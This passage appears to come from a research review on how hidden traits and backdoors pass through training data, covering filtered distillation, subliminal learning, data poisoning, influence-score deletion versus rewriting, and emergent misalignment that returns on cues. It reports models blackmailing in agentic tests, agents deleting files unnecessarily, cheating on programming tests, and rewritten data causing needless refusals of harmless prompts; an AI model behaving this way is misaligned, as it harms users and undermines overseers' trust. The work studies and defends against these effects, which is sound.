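The researchers then mixed Gemini and Olmo responses within one training set. When they randomly chose which model's response to use for each prompt, date doubt rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the responses. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail seemed to require less Gemini data.

The researchers then looked for groups of prompts that mattered more than others. A language model picked out 734 prompts where the Gemini or Olmo response mentioned a date, and 540 where either response involved role-play. For each group, they trained Gemini 3 Flash on four versions of the data. The following pattern appeared for date doubt in the date group and for blackmail in the role-play group.

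| Responses to the chosen prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Prompts deleted | Olmo | Absent |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| Prompts deleted | Gemini | Present |

Using Olmo's responses for 5 to 7 percent of the prompts removed the trait, even though Gemini had written the rest. Deleting those prompts instead had almost no effect.

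The team describes these groups as both sufficient and necessary for the traits. "Sufficient" seems right, since Gemini's responses to a few hundred prompts installed the trait in a model that otherwise learned from Olmo's data. "Necessary" is misleading, because the trait survived when those responses were removed and disappeared only when they were replaced with different responses to the same kind of prompt. Replacement removes Gemini's example and adds an example of another way to respond, and in these experiments nearly all of the effect came from the addition.

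Blackmail was also surprisingly easy to install. It increased when the researchers used Gemini's responses for only 89 prompts, 0.89 percent of the set. These were prompts from WildGuardMix, one of the safety collections in the Olmo data, that Gemini or Olmo had refused to answer. Most other small additions of Gemini data also increased blackmail, including some with no obvious connection to it. Date doubt increased more than the amount of Gemini data would predict only when the prompts mentioned dates.

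The fine-tuned Olmo model almost never noticed that it could blackmail anyone, so its failure to do so probably reflects a lack of ability. This weakens the blackmail comparison but matters less for the main result, because Gemini 3 Flash noticed the opportunity only slightly less often after training on Olmo's responses, yet was less likely to act on it than after training on any other teacher's. The team calls its results preliminary, and it tested only a few groups of prompts, chosen largely by guesswork.

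### Which explanations the swaps weaken

The researchers began with seven possible reasons why filtering fails. Three of them have little to do with the responses. Pretraining might have fixed the trait so firmly that any fine-tuning data would bring it out. The fine-tuning prompts might include too little about situations like the test, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Or the prompts themselves might make the model behave strangely, as a training set of only trick questions could. Changing only the responses removed date doubt and blackmail, which is evidence against all three explanations for those traits. The prompts remain a possible cause of negative emotion.

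Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which the student learns from statistical traces of the teacher in the responses that are unrelated to their meaning. This usually requires the teacher and student to have started training from the same parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not, so the team counts the result as evidence against this explanation.

The student might also learn from the data that it is Gemini, then behave the way Gemini behaves in the student's pretraining data. The simplest version of this explanation predicts that Gemini's traits will appear and disappear together. They did not, so a single learned identity is unlikely to explain all three traits.

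Two explanations remain. The more ordinary one is that the filter misses mild examples and the student generalizes from them to stronger forms. For instance, a model that has learned to play along with fictional scenarios may treat the blackmail test as another role to play. The researchers think something like this explains why role-play prompts matter so much.

The other explanation extends the persona selection model. On this view, training favors whichever character would most plausibly have written all of the responses. If the character who writes like Gemini also doubts the date, a student can acquire the doubt without reading any examples of it. Deleting 734 responses about dates removes some evidence for that character, but more than 9,000 other responses still provide evidence for it. Replacing the 734 responses adds evidence for a character who accepts the date.

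Character selection explains the difference between deletion and replacement well, but so does ordinary generalization, since the replacement responses teach the correct behavior directly. The team considers the smooth rise of date doubt in the random mixtures only mild evidence for character selection. The selective effects are harder to explain by character selection. Changing the role-play responses altered blackmail without an unusual effect on date doubt, so training can't simply have switched the model between a complete Gemini character and a complete Olmo one. If training selects a character, it must also be able to change some of that character's traits separately.

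### A replication with open models

Few people outside Google can fine-tune a pretrained Gemini model, but *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), a later study of inherited traits, cites an open replication by Arthur Conmy. Conmy used 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo collection, with publicly available teachers and students from different model families, and found that negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship could all pass from teacher to student despite filtering.

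Deletion and replacement also had different effects in the blackmail experiment. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in nearly every run. The student, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, did so in 4.7 percent of runs before training on Gemma's responses and 25.8 percent afterward. Conmy identified 844 prompts related to role-play, about 4 percent of the training set. When these prompts were deleted, the rate was 26.2 percent. When Gemma's responses to them were instead replaced with responses from Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely blackmails, the rate fell to 8.7 percent.

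The trait did not transfer to every student model. Qwen's 9-billion-parameter base model blackmailed in at most 1 percent of runs after training on Gemma's responses. The successful experiment started from Nemotron, which had already been post-trained, while the Gemini experiments started from purely pretrained models.

Conmy trained the Qwen base model on responses from Gemma 3 27B after removing any that a judge rated 1 out of 10 or higher for negative emotion. The student still averaged 0.68. A stricter filter that removed about twice as many responses lowered this only to 0.63, and both students scored well above one trained on responses from a Llama model. Most of the emotion was mild, though, and far weaker than the teacher's. The choice of teacher affected negative emotion here, whereas in the Gemini experiment it depended mainly on the prompts.

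Conmy also tested whether the student was imitating what it knew about Gemma. Removing every response that mentioned Google, Gemma or a related name stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but the student still expressed just as much negative emotion. This is further evidence against the idea that a student first learns which model it is and then acts accordingly.

A small Llama base model learned censorship from Qwen3.5-9B's responses even though the filter found very little to remove. Qwen denies about 44 percent of documented facts on topics that are sensitive in China. The Llama model denied about 1 percent before training on Qwen's responses and about 35 percent afterward, although Conmy had deleted the 4 responses out of 20,000 that a judge considered sensitive. Adding 660 new prompts about China with honest answers from a Gemma model cut the rate to about 5 percent, while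 adding the same prompts with Qwen's answers raised it to 48 percent. However, the judge's criteria may have been too narrow, as early follow-up work suggests that Qwen's responses about politics in general could be responsible.

### Subliminal learning

A filter can always miss something related to a naturally occurring trait, so planting a trait gives researchers more control. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only outputs that consisted of numbers in a strict format, then trained a copy of the original model on them. When asked about its favorite animal, the student chose owls much more often than before. The method also worked with other animals and with trees, and with code or written-out reasoning in place of numbers. Misalignment could also pass to a student through numbers or written-out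 reasoning. Neither language models nor the researchers could find signs of the trait in the data.

The effect generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. A simplified version assumes that the teacher differs from the shared starting model by a small change in parameters, *Δ*. For a given input, this changes the output by about *JΔ*, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If the student trains to match the teacher's output under squared error, its first small step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*JΔ*. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

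$$
\Delta^{\top} J^{\top} J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^{2} \geq 0
$$

so imitation cannot move the student away from the teacher on any input, even one that has nothing to do with owls. A student that starts from different parameters has a different *J*, and the guarantee no longer holds.

This argument applies most directly when the student is trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token. The effect also occurs when the student is trained only on tokens sampled from the teacher, which *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out is more puzzling.

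### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer*, published in February 2026, shows that hidden traits can pass between different model families, so choosing a teacher from another family is not enough to avoid them. Draganov and colleagues replaced the number lists with ordinary requests from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions. They told the teacher, either Gemma 3 12B or GPT-4.1, to answer concisely and to feel positively about a target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They removed every response that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target, then had a language model check the rest three times and discarded anything it rated as even slightly favorable to the target.

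The filtered data looked like a set of short answers. One response converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit, and another defines an API as a software intermediary. After training on such data, models from the GPT, Gemma and Olmo families named the target far more often when asked for a favorite religion, leader or country. Students trained on equivalent data from a neutral teacher almost never did. The strength of the effect was hard to predict. In further tests, Qwen3-14B trained on Gemma's data named Reagan 96 percent of the time but Catholicism only 12 percent.

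The researchers then tried stronger defenses on the filtered data. One used a judge that was given the target, the teacher and exactly how the attack worked. Another used a different model to paraphrase every response. As a control, they removed 10 percent of the data at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on each resulting version of Gemma's data.

| Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
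|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Paraphrasing weakened the preference in most cases but did not reliably remove it. In the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, it lowered the rate for Reagan from 78 to 24 percent, although the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36 to 52 percent. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the judge and paraphrasing marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing. Each percentage comes from about 50 questions, so the smaller differences mean little.

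The same teacher wrote the whole dataset, and the informed judge flagged less than 6 percent of the responses for any target, so the rest stayed in. In the United Kingdom data, one flagged response began a message of sympathy with "Oh, love", and another listed bin liners among things people forget for a party. Neither mentions Britain, but both sound British. The researchers suggest that many models learn such associations during pretraining, which would explain how a preference can cross between model families. Open-ended prompts, which constrain the teacher's wording less, transmitted the preference better. Five thousand of them led to mentions of Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20 percent for the same number of moderately open-ended prompts.

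The preference depended on the percentage of poisoned data, whereas the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied depended on the number of poisoned documents. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean responses was as effective as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean responses, which is also 40% poisoned.

### Where the signal lies

Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the Phantom Transfer data to study subtle signals distributed across a dataset. Their method, GradDiff, identifies a planted trait that is not known in advance. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, reports that GradDiff labeled the four datasets British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. These themes fit the idea that the responses carry faint associations with their targets, so a person could recognize at least some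 meaning in the signal.

The rest of the study's figures here also come second-hand from Barlark. Gemma 3 12B served as both teacher and student. Each of 4,000 poisoned responses had a clean counterpart, written by the same model without the planted preference, so the researchers could replace a response without changing its prompt. They developed a method called SwapMagic to find the replacements that would matter most.

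Replacing a selected 1 percent of the poisoned responses, or about 40, lowered the rate at which the student mentioned the target from 63 to 31 percent. Replacing 40 chosen at random lowered it only to 61 percent, and replacing 40 chosen by a language model judge lowered it to 54 percent. If all the responses had contributed equally, replacing 40 could not have halved the rate, so the signal was quite concentrated. But a student trained with the other 3,960 poisoned responses still mentioned the target about a third of the time.

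The reverse test supports the same conclusion. The researchers started with the clean data and swapped in half of the poisoned responses. A random half produced no mentions, while the half that SwapMagic chose produced a mention rate of 66 percent. That is slightly above the rate for the full poisoned set, so the responses SwapMagic left out added nothing measurable.

Many documents seem to carry the signal, but very unevenly, and a reader or a judge that scores documents one at a time mostly can't tell which ones matter. The Gemini experiments loosely fit this pattern. Changing a small group of responses had a large effect, but the trait survived when such a group was deleted because the remaining responses still carried enough of it. However, the responses in each group shared a visible topic, and nobody has ranked Gemini's individual responses in the same way.

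The important documents may also differ from one training run to the next. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) used no teacher model. The researchers trained models on lists of random numbers and excluded selected numbers from the loss, so the models never learned to predict them. This was enough to change a model's favorite animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between runs of the same model with a different random seed or data order. A number's effect therefore depended on the state of the model being trained, not on a general link between that number and an animal such as the elephant.

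A document's effect can also depend on the other documents in the training set, as when clean lists strengthened the German-language backdoor. In one experiment in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), training a model only on examples of cheating on programming tests, all with a prompt that asked for cheating, left its misalignment at about the original 7 percent. When the same kind of examples made up a fifth of an otherwise clean set, misalignment under that prompt rose to 16 percent. Testing the cheating examples on their own would therefore have made them look harmless.

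### More data makes a hidden trait more specific

A faint signal spread over many documents should become easier to learn as the dataset grows. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, tested this with number lists from teachers that each preferred one of 16 animals. For each animal *c*, they measured *Δ_c*, the amount by which the student's preference for it exceeded that of a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. They then compared the teacher's animal *τ* with its strongest rival:

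$$
\Gamma_\tau = \Delta_\tau - \max_{c \neq \tau} \Delta_c
$$

A positive value means that the teacher's own animal gained more than any other. With 1,000 examples, this was true for only 2 of the 16 animals, though the students often learned to prefer a similar animal, such as lions when the teacher preferred tigers. With 40,000 examples, it was true for 14.

Dong and colleagues held the total amount of training at 60,000 examples, repeating examples where needed, and found that the preference grew stronger as the number of different examples increased. This is what one would expect if each list contains a weak and noisy clue. A small trial run can therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale. With a teacher told to be evil, the share of unsafe answers rose from about 11 percent at 10,000 number lists to 34 percent at 40,000, compared with 2 percent for the neutral control.

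### Chance, drift and conflicting results

Many of these results come from only a few training runs, and the runs can differ widely. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher to delete files and accounts unnecessarily, then trained students on the teacher's work on safe tasks. Students the same size as the teacher chose a destructive action first in an average of 35.5 percent of ambiguous tasks, up from 1.2 percent before training, but the rate ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent across the three training seeds.

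The filter was a further complication because it kept between 64 and 245 of the teacher's 400 work records, depending on the seed, but nearly all of the control teachers' records. Dang and colleagues warn that such a filter can leave a pattern in the dataset as a whole that checking individual records would not reveal.

Fine-tuning on any data can change a model's answer to a question like "What is your favorite tree?". *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that researchers can mistake this drift for a trait the teacher passed on, and that they may be tempted to focus on the traits that did transfer. The neutral-teacher controls in *Phantom Transfer* and in Dong and colleagues' experiments guard against the first problem but not the second.

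Some traits don't transfer. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash as a teacher to improve American models' financial reasoning. The teacher was 45 percentage points more censored on questions sensitive in China than on matched questions, yet its students were no more censored than the models they started from. The researchers work for CTGT, which promotes a model for this kind of financial work, so they had an interest in the result. It could still be correct and compatible with Conmy's. Conmy's teacher answered a broad mix of prompts, while a teacher's other habits are probably less likely to show in answers to financial problems.

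## Deleting or rewriting the same examples

In the experiments with Gemini and Nemotron, replacing responses removed traits that deleting the examples did not. The researchers picked the prompts by topic and took the new responses from another model. In September 2026, Luo and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They chose a small set of fine-tuning examples by influence score, then deleted it, doubled its weight or rewrote its responses. They did the same to random sets of the same size.

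Rosser and Lee found that deleting examples with high influence scores often works no better than deleting random ones. One possible explanation is that the scores pick the wrong examples. Another is that they pick useful examples, but deletion is a weak way to use them.

### Four treatments of 1,600 examples

The main behavior was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected such questions from 20 datasets, including some that rest on a false premise and some that ask for something nobody knows. They found that fine-tuning models to reason made abstention 24 percent worse on average, so ordinary post-training can erode this behavior.

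Luo and colleagues fine-tuned four open models (OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B). Every run started from the base model and used the same 64,000 examples from a version of Tülu 3, in the same order. To rank the examples, the researchers paired each of 300 separate questions, most of them unanswerable, with a short reply that declines to answer. They used EK-FAC to estimate how much each training example raised or lowered the probability of those replies. The 1,600 highest-ranked examples, 2.5 percent of the data, should strengthen abstention, and the 1,600 lowest-ranked should weaken it.

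One low-ranked prompt is the question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know". The original response describes "atmospheric and thematic similarities" between them. Deletion removes the prompt and this response, and upweighting counts the pair twice. Supportive rewriting keeps the prompt but replaces the response with one of 80 stock replies, such as one beginning "I cannot independently verify the premises underlying your question". Opposed rewriting instead uses one of 20 stock replies, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

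These replacements are crude. None mentions music, and the opposed reply also doesn't answer the question, so it teaches the model to be willing to answer more than to make up an answer. On average, each supportive reply appears 20 times in the rewritten set and each opposed reply 80 times.

### Results on unanswerable questions

Deletion and upweighting had weak and erratic effects throughout training, and neither reliably did more than doing the same to random examples. Deleting the top-ranked examples or doubling the weight of the bottom-ranked ones should have weakened abstention, but sometimes strengthened it. Using other weights or deleting 3,200 examples instead of 1,600 did not help.

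Supportive rewriting raised the abstention rate, and opposed rewriting lowered it. Rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after supportive rewriting.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
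| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The better of the two selected sets raised abstention by 14 to 21 percentage points, compared with at most about 5 for random examples. Rewriting top-ranked examples often had a large early effect that faded, while the effect of rewriting bottom-ranked examples tended to grow over time. Gemma was an exception, as its bottom-ranked set did little better than a random one.

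The models also abstained more often when they should have answered. Rewriting the bottom-ranked examples lowered the share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that were justified from 77 to 68 percent, though overall accuracy stayed at 70 percent. The gains were largest on questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two kinds used to compute the scores, and much smaller on subjective questions and questions that lacked necessary context. The smallest model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 39 to about 36 percent, but rewriting random examples had a similar effect.

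### Refusing harmful requests

The researchers repeated the comparison on OLMo2-7B with refusal of harmful requests as the target. They ranked the examples again, using 300 harmful prompts with refusals, and wrote 100 stock replies that cite safety rules. The next table gives scores on four safety tests, from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The WildJailbreak column covers only harmful requests, many of them disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

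| Treatment | Examples | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Do Anything Now | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.693 | 0.516 |
| Deletion | Top-ranked | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.667 | 0.472 |
| Deletion | Bottom-ranked | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.677 | 0.516 |
| Deletion | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.643 | 0.600 |
| Supportive rewriting | Top-ranked | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.750 | 0.252 |
| Supportive rewriting | Bottom-ranked | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.700 | 0.368 |
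| Supportive rewriting | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.673 | 0.504 |
| Opposed rewriting | Top-ranked | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.567 | 0.252 |
| Opposed rewriting | Bottom-ranked | 0.471 | 0.584 | 0.547 | 0.420 |
| Opposed rewriting | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.520 | 0.444 |

On WildJailbreak, deletion lowered the score from 0.792 to between 0.763 and 0.784, and random deletion lowered it the most. Rewriting the top-ranked examples raised the score to 0.880 or lowered it to 0.334, depending on the new responses.

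Rosser and Lee did reduce refusal by deleting examples, and the makeup of the data may explain the difference. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the original collection of 939,344 prompts, about 111,000 of which concern safety or other requests that a model should decline. If the 64,000 examples here had the same proportions, they included about 7,600 such prompts, and deleting 1,600 examples would leave at least 6,000 of them. Rosser and Lee's sample probably contained only about 1,000 safety examples, and they deleted 2,500 examples at a time.

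Supportive rewriting also seems to have caused needless refusals, though the evidence is ambiguous. Luo and colleagues cite a drop in the XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252. But XSTest includes both dangerous questions and harmless ones that sound dangerous, so a model can score badly by refusing too much or too little. Opposed rewriting of the same examples also produced a score of 0.252.

Harmless prompts from WildJailbreak provide a better check. The score on these prompts rose from 0.644 to 0.764 after supportive rewriting and fell to 0.288 after opposed rewriting. The researchers present higher scores as better on this test too, but the score is probably a refusal rate, because it fell when the model learned to comply. If so, the model refused 76 percent of these harmless prompts after supportive rewriting, up from 64 percent.

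### How much the choice of examples mattered

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores find examples that can be used to change a behavior, but that deleting or upweighting those examples is an ineffective way to do it. The abstention results support the first claim, since rewriting selected examples usually worked much better than rewriting random ones.

The refusal results are more mixed. Opposed rewriting of random examples lowered the WildJailbreak score to 0.346, almost as far as rewriting the top-ranked examples and further than rewriting the bottom-ranked ones. Training the model to comply with any 1,600 prompts was apparently enough to lower that score. Selection mattered more on HarmBench, where the score fell to 0.416 with top-ranked examples and 0.631 with random ones. On Do Anything Now, a collection of jailbreak prompts, random examples lowered the score slightly more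 than either selected set.

Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking also worked well, although their original responses should have had opposite effects. In OLMo2-1B, ranking examples by the absolute value of their scores worked well too. The scores may therefore be better at finding prompts related to abstention than at predicting whether the original responses make the model abstain more or less.

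An analysis of the model's activations fits this explanation. Luo and colleagues trained a probe to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and it placed examples from both ends of the ranking toward the unanswerable side. Selecting the examples furthest to that side worked about as well as selecting by influence score for opposed rewriting, but much less well for supportive rewriting. The researchers suggest that many of those examples already had responses that abstain, so there was little to improve. The ranking from OLMo2-1B also generally beat random selection when they applied it to the other three models, so a prompt's usefulness does not depend entirely on the model.

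There is a simpler reason to expect rewriting to do more than deletion. Suppose that influence scores were perfectly accurate for small changes, and let *S* be the selected set and *N* the number of training examples. If rewriting turns example *zᵢ* into *z̃ᵢ*, the predicted changes in the measured behavior *f* are

$$
\Delta f_{\text{delete}} \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\mathcal{I}_f(z_i),
\qquad
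\Delta f_{\text{rewrite}} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\left[\mathcal{I}_f(\tilde z_i)-\mathcal{I}_f(z_i)\right]
$$

Rewriting an example removes its old effect, as deletion does, and adds the effect of the new version. The new effect can be large even if the old one is close to zero. Luo and colleagues computed scores for the rewritten examples and found that supportive rewriting raised scores in every group. The increase was largest for the bottom-ranked examples, whose scores changed from negative to positive.

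The experiment therefore shows that the prompts in the original examples work well for teaching abstention, but not that the original examples were an important cause of how often the model abstained. A further run could keep the original examples and add the 1,600 rewritten ones. If that worked as well as replacement, removing the old responses would have contributed almost nothing. The weak effects of deletion suggest that it would, although the old and new responses to the same prompt could interfere with each other.

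### Why influence scores can fail to predict deletion

Influence scores estimate the effect of tiny changes in the weight given to training examples, whereas Luo and colleagues deleted 1,600 examples at once. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested predictions for large groups of examples and found that they were often far off in size but still correlated well with the actual effects. They also showed theoretically that this correlation need not hold in general. *Rescaled Influence Functions* reports that the standard method tends to underestimate the effect of removing examples when a model, even a very simple one, has many parameters relative to its training data.

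Deleting a single example can also have a different effect from the one predicted. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch in neural networks to three causes:

- The score describes an adjustment to a trained model, but retraining starts again from the original parameters and can arrive at a different solution.
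- To make the calculation stable, researchers add a term that keeps the parameters close to their current values.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining has nothing to do with the deleted example.

Errors from the straight-line approximation and from the approximate Hessian calculation were much smaller in most of their networks. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give fairly accurate estimates of how the trained model would change if it fitted one example less well while keeping its other predictions about the same. This is different from deleting the data and retraining, which shows what the model would learn from everything else.

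Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found that one example's influence on another can change sign as a model learns, so a ranking of examples calculated at one point in training may be wrong at another.

The scores can also measure something other than the behavior of interest. Luo and colleagues ranked examples by their effect on the probability of particular replies, but their benchmark counts an abstention in any wording. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that changes in a model's parameters need not correspond to changes in its behavior. In one of their tests, a Llama 2 model learned to give harmful answers from a fine-tuning set with 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones. Three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example as most influential at most 7 percent of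 the time, while a method that compares internal activations did so 98 percent of the time. None of the three was EK-FAC, but the result resembles Rosser and Lee's test with risky financial advice, in which a probe found more of the bad examples than EK-FAC did.

A more accurate calculation can predict the effects of at least some deletions. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) computed exact influence by working backward through every step of a training run in *MAGIC*. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on instructions, then removed a random 1 percent of the data and retrained with the same random choices. Across many such deletions, the predicted and actual losses on test questions had an average rank correlation of 0.97, while the predictions of EK-FAC and TRAK were no better than guessing. The exact method became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20 percent.

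This result weakens the case against deletion. Luo and colleagues removed only 2.5 percent of the data in their main runs, and EK-FAC may have chosen the wrong examples. Exact scores might find a set whose removal has a clear effect, and calculating them would not necessarily take too much compute. Each calculation takes about three to five times as long as training the model, so scoring many predictions separately takes a long time. But *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single calculation can cover any weighted combination of test questions, such as the average over 300 questions that Luo and colleagues used to rank their examples.

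Even exact scores might not make deletion effective. The 0.97 correlation means the method ranked the effects of different deletions well, but those effects could still be small. If the remaining 62,400 examples support a behavior, an accurate method should predict that deleting 1,600 will hardly change it. Exact scores also apply only to one training run, as the arithmetic experiments in *MathaMAGICal* showed.

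### Stages and behaviors beyond the experiment

All of these runs used supervised fine-tuning, with one pass over the data and about 500 updates. No preference tuning or reinforcement learning followed, so it is unclear whether the effects of rewriting would last in a finished assistant. The refusal test covered only the early part of fine-tuning, when the model's safety scores were still rising. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, so similar results across four small models are limited evidence about much larger ones.

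Luo and colleagues say their method is best suited to behaviors with a clear opposite. A stock sentence can turn an answer into a refusal whatever the prompt, but it would not work for a habit such as presenting both sides of a question, because each replacement would have to answer its own prompt in a different way. Google DeepMind could replace Gemini's responses with another model's, but this requires a model without the unwanted trait. More fundamentally, most pretraining documents have no separate prompt to keep while the response changes.

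## Undoing a behavior by adding new examples

Unlike deleting or rewriting old examples, adding new ones doesn't require the developer to find the documents that caused the behavior. But the model retains what it learned from those documents, so it may still show the behavior in situations the new examples don't cover.

### Repairing a misaligned model with about 140 examples

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes the quickest repair. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. They then immediately fine-tuned it on correct examples, either secure code or good health advice.

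They measured misalignment with 44 prompts, such as "hey I feel bored" and a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded the answers and counted those that showed malicious intent toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After 35 updates on four examples each, which comes to 140 examples, the misalignment score was 0.1 percent with secure code and 0.5 percent with health advice. The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.

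Removing this behavior took far fewer examples than installing it. When the researchers mixed secure and insecure code in a set of 6,000 examples, even mild misalignment did not appear until about three quarters of them were insecure. The order of training also seems to matter, since 1,500 secure examples mixed in with the insecure ones did not fully prevent misalignment, but about 140 nearly eliminated it when they came last.

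The health advice could not have taught the model anything about secure code. It probably worked because GPT-4o had been a well-behaved assistant until just before the experiment, and a little ordinary training was enough to restore that behavior. A model that has had a habit since mid-training has never been an assistant without it, so it has no earlier behavior to restore.

The repair was also incomplete. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehavior declined, but after 180 updates some kinds were still above their original level. The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers limit their conclusion to this type of misalignment.

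Another of their measurements suggests that a model can change internally even when its misalignment score stays low. They found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that corresponds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. When only 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, activity along this direction rose substantially, but the misalignment score was still zero.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

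In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether repaired models misbehave when a question resembles the bad training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary requests with helpful and harmless answers. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The instruction is unrelated to harm but makes the questions resemble the coding tasks.

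After 10,000 good examples, the models almost never gave a misaligned answer to the plain questions. With the Python instruction, they did so 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times as often as without it, while the original GPT-4o never did.

This is weak evidence of hidden misalignment. The 0.41 percent is only about ten answers out of 2,400, from three training runs. Models whose training data was 90 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers to the same cued questions 25 percent of the time, so the later training had evidently removed most of the cued misalignment too. However, the pattern recurred in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a different collection of good examples.

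Mixing good and bad examples in a single training set hid much more of the misalignment. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of the plain questions, even when 90 percent of its examples were insecure code. With the Python instruction, the rate was 22.3 percent in GPT-4o and 31.2 percent in GPT-4.1 when insecure code made up only a fifth of the data. A developer who relied on the plain questions would have concluded that the good examples had prevented the misalignment.

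The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the others were safe. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip.

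Larger effects have appeared in more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the earlier misalignment remained on tests where the model worked as an agent.

Choosing the good examples carefully can reduce this problem. *ContextLift* (2026) describes models trained on bad advice about security, law or medicine. Without a countermeasure, 34 to 38 percent of their answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned. Mixing in general safety examples lowered this to between 1.9 and 5.6 percent, but much of the misalignment returned when the prompt included a single sentence suggesting the subject of the bad advice. The researchers then replaced half of the safety examples with rewritten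 copies designed to break the link between that subject and misbehavior. The table shows the share of misaligned answers when the prompt included such a sentence.

| Safety examples mixed into training | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| General examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| The same general examples, used twice | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half replaced with rewritten copies | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

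Repeating the general examples did not help, so their content mattered more than their number. The rewritten examples stopped the misalignment from spreading but did not weaken the narrow behavior that caused it. When asked for advice in the subject it had trained on, the model still gave misaligned answers 93 to 99 percent of the time.

### Clean examples that create a backdoor

In these experiments, adding good examples did not remove all of the misalignment. Good examples can also produce misalignment that the bad examples alone would not have caused. Clarke and colleagues call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. In one case, a German-language backdoor appeared only after they added clean number lists. In another, examples of cheating caused more misalignment when they made up only a fifth of the training set.

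Each cheating example came with an instruction saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers use such instructions, called inoculation prompts, so that a model associates the cheating with the instruction and behaves normally when the instruction is absent. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks, with an instruction to be a helpful assistant.

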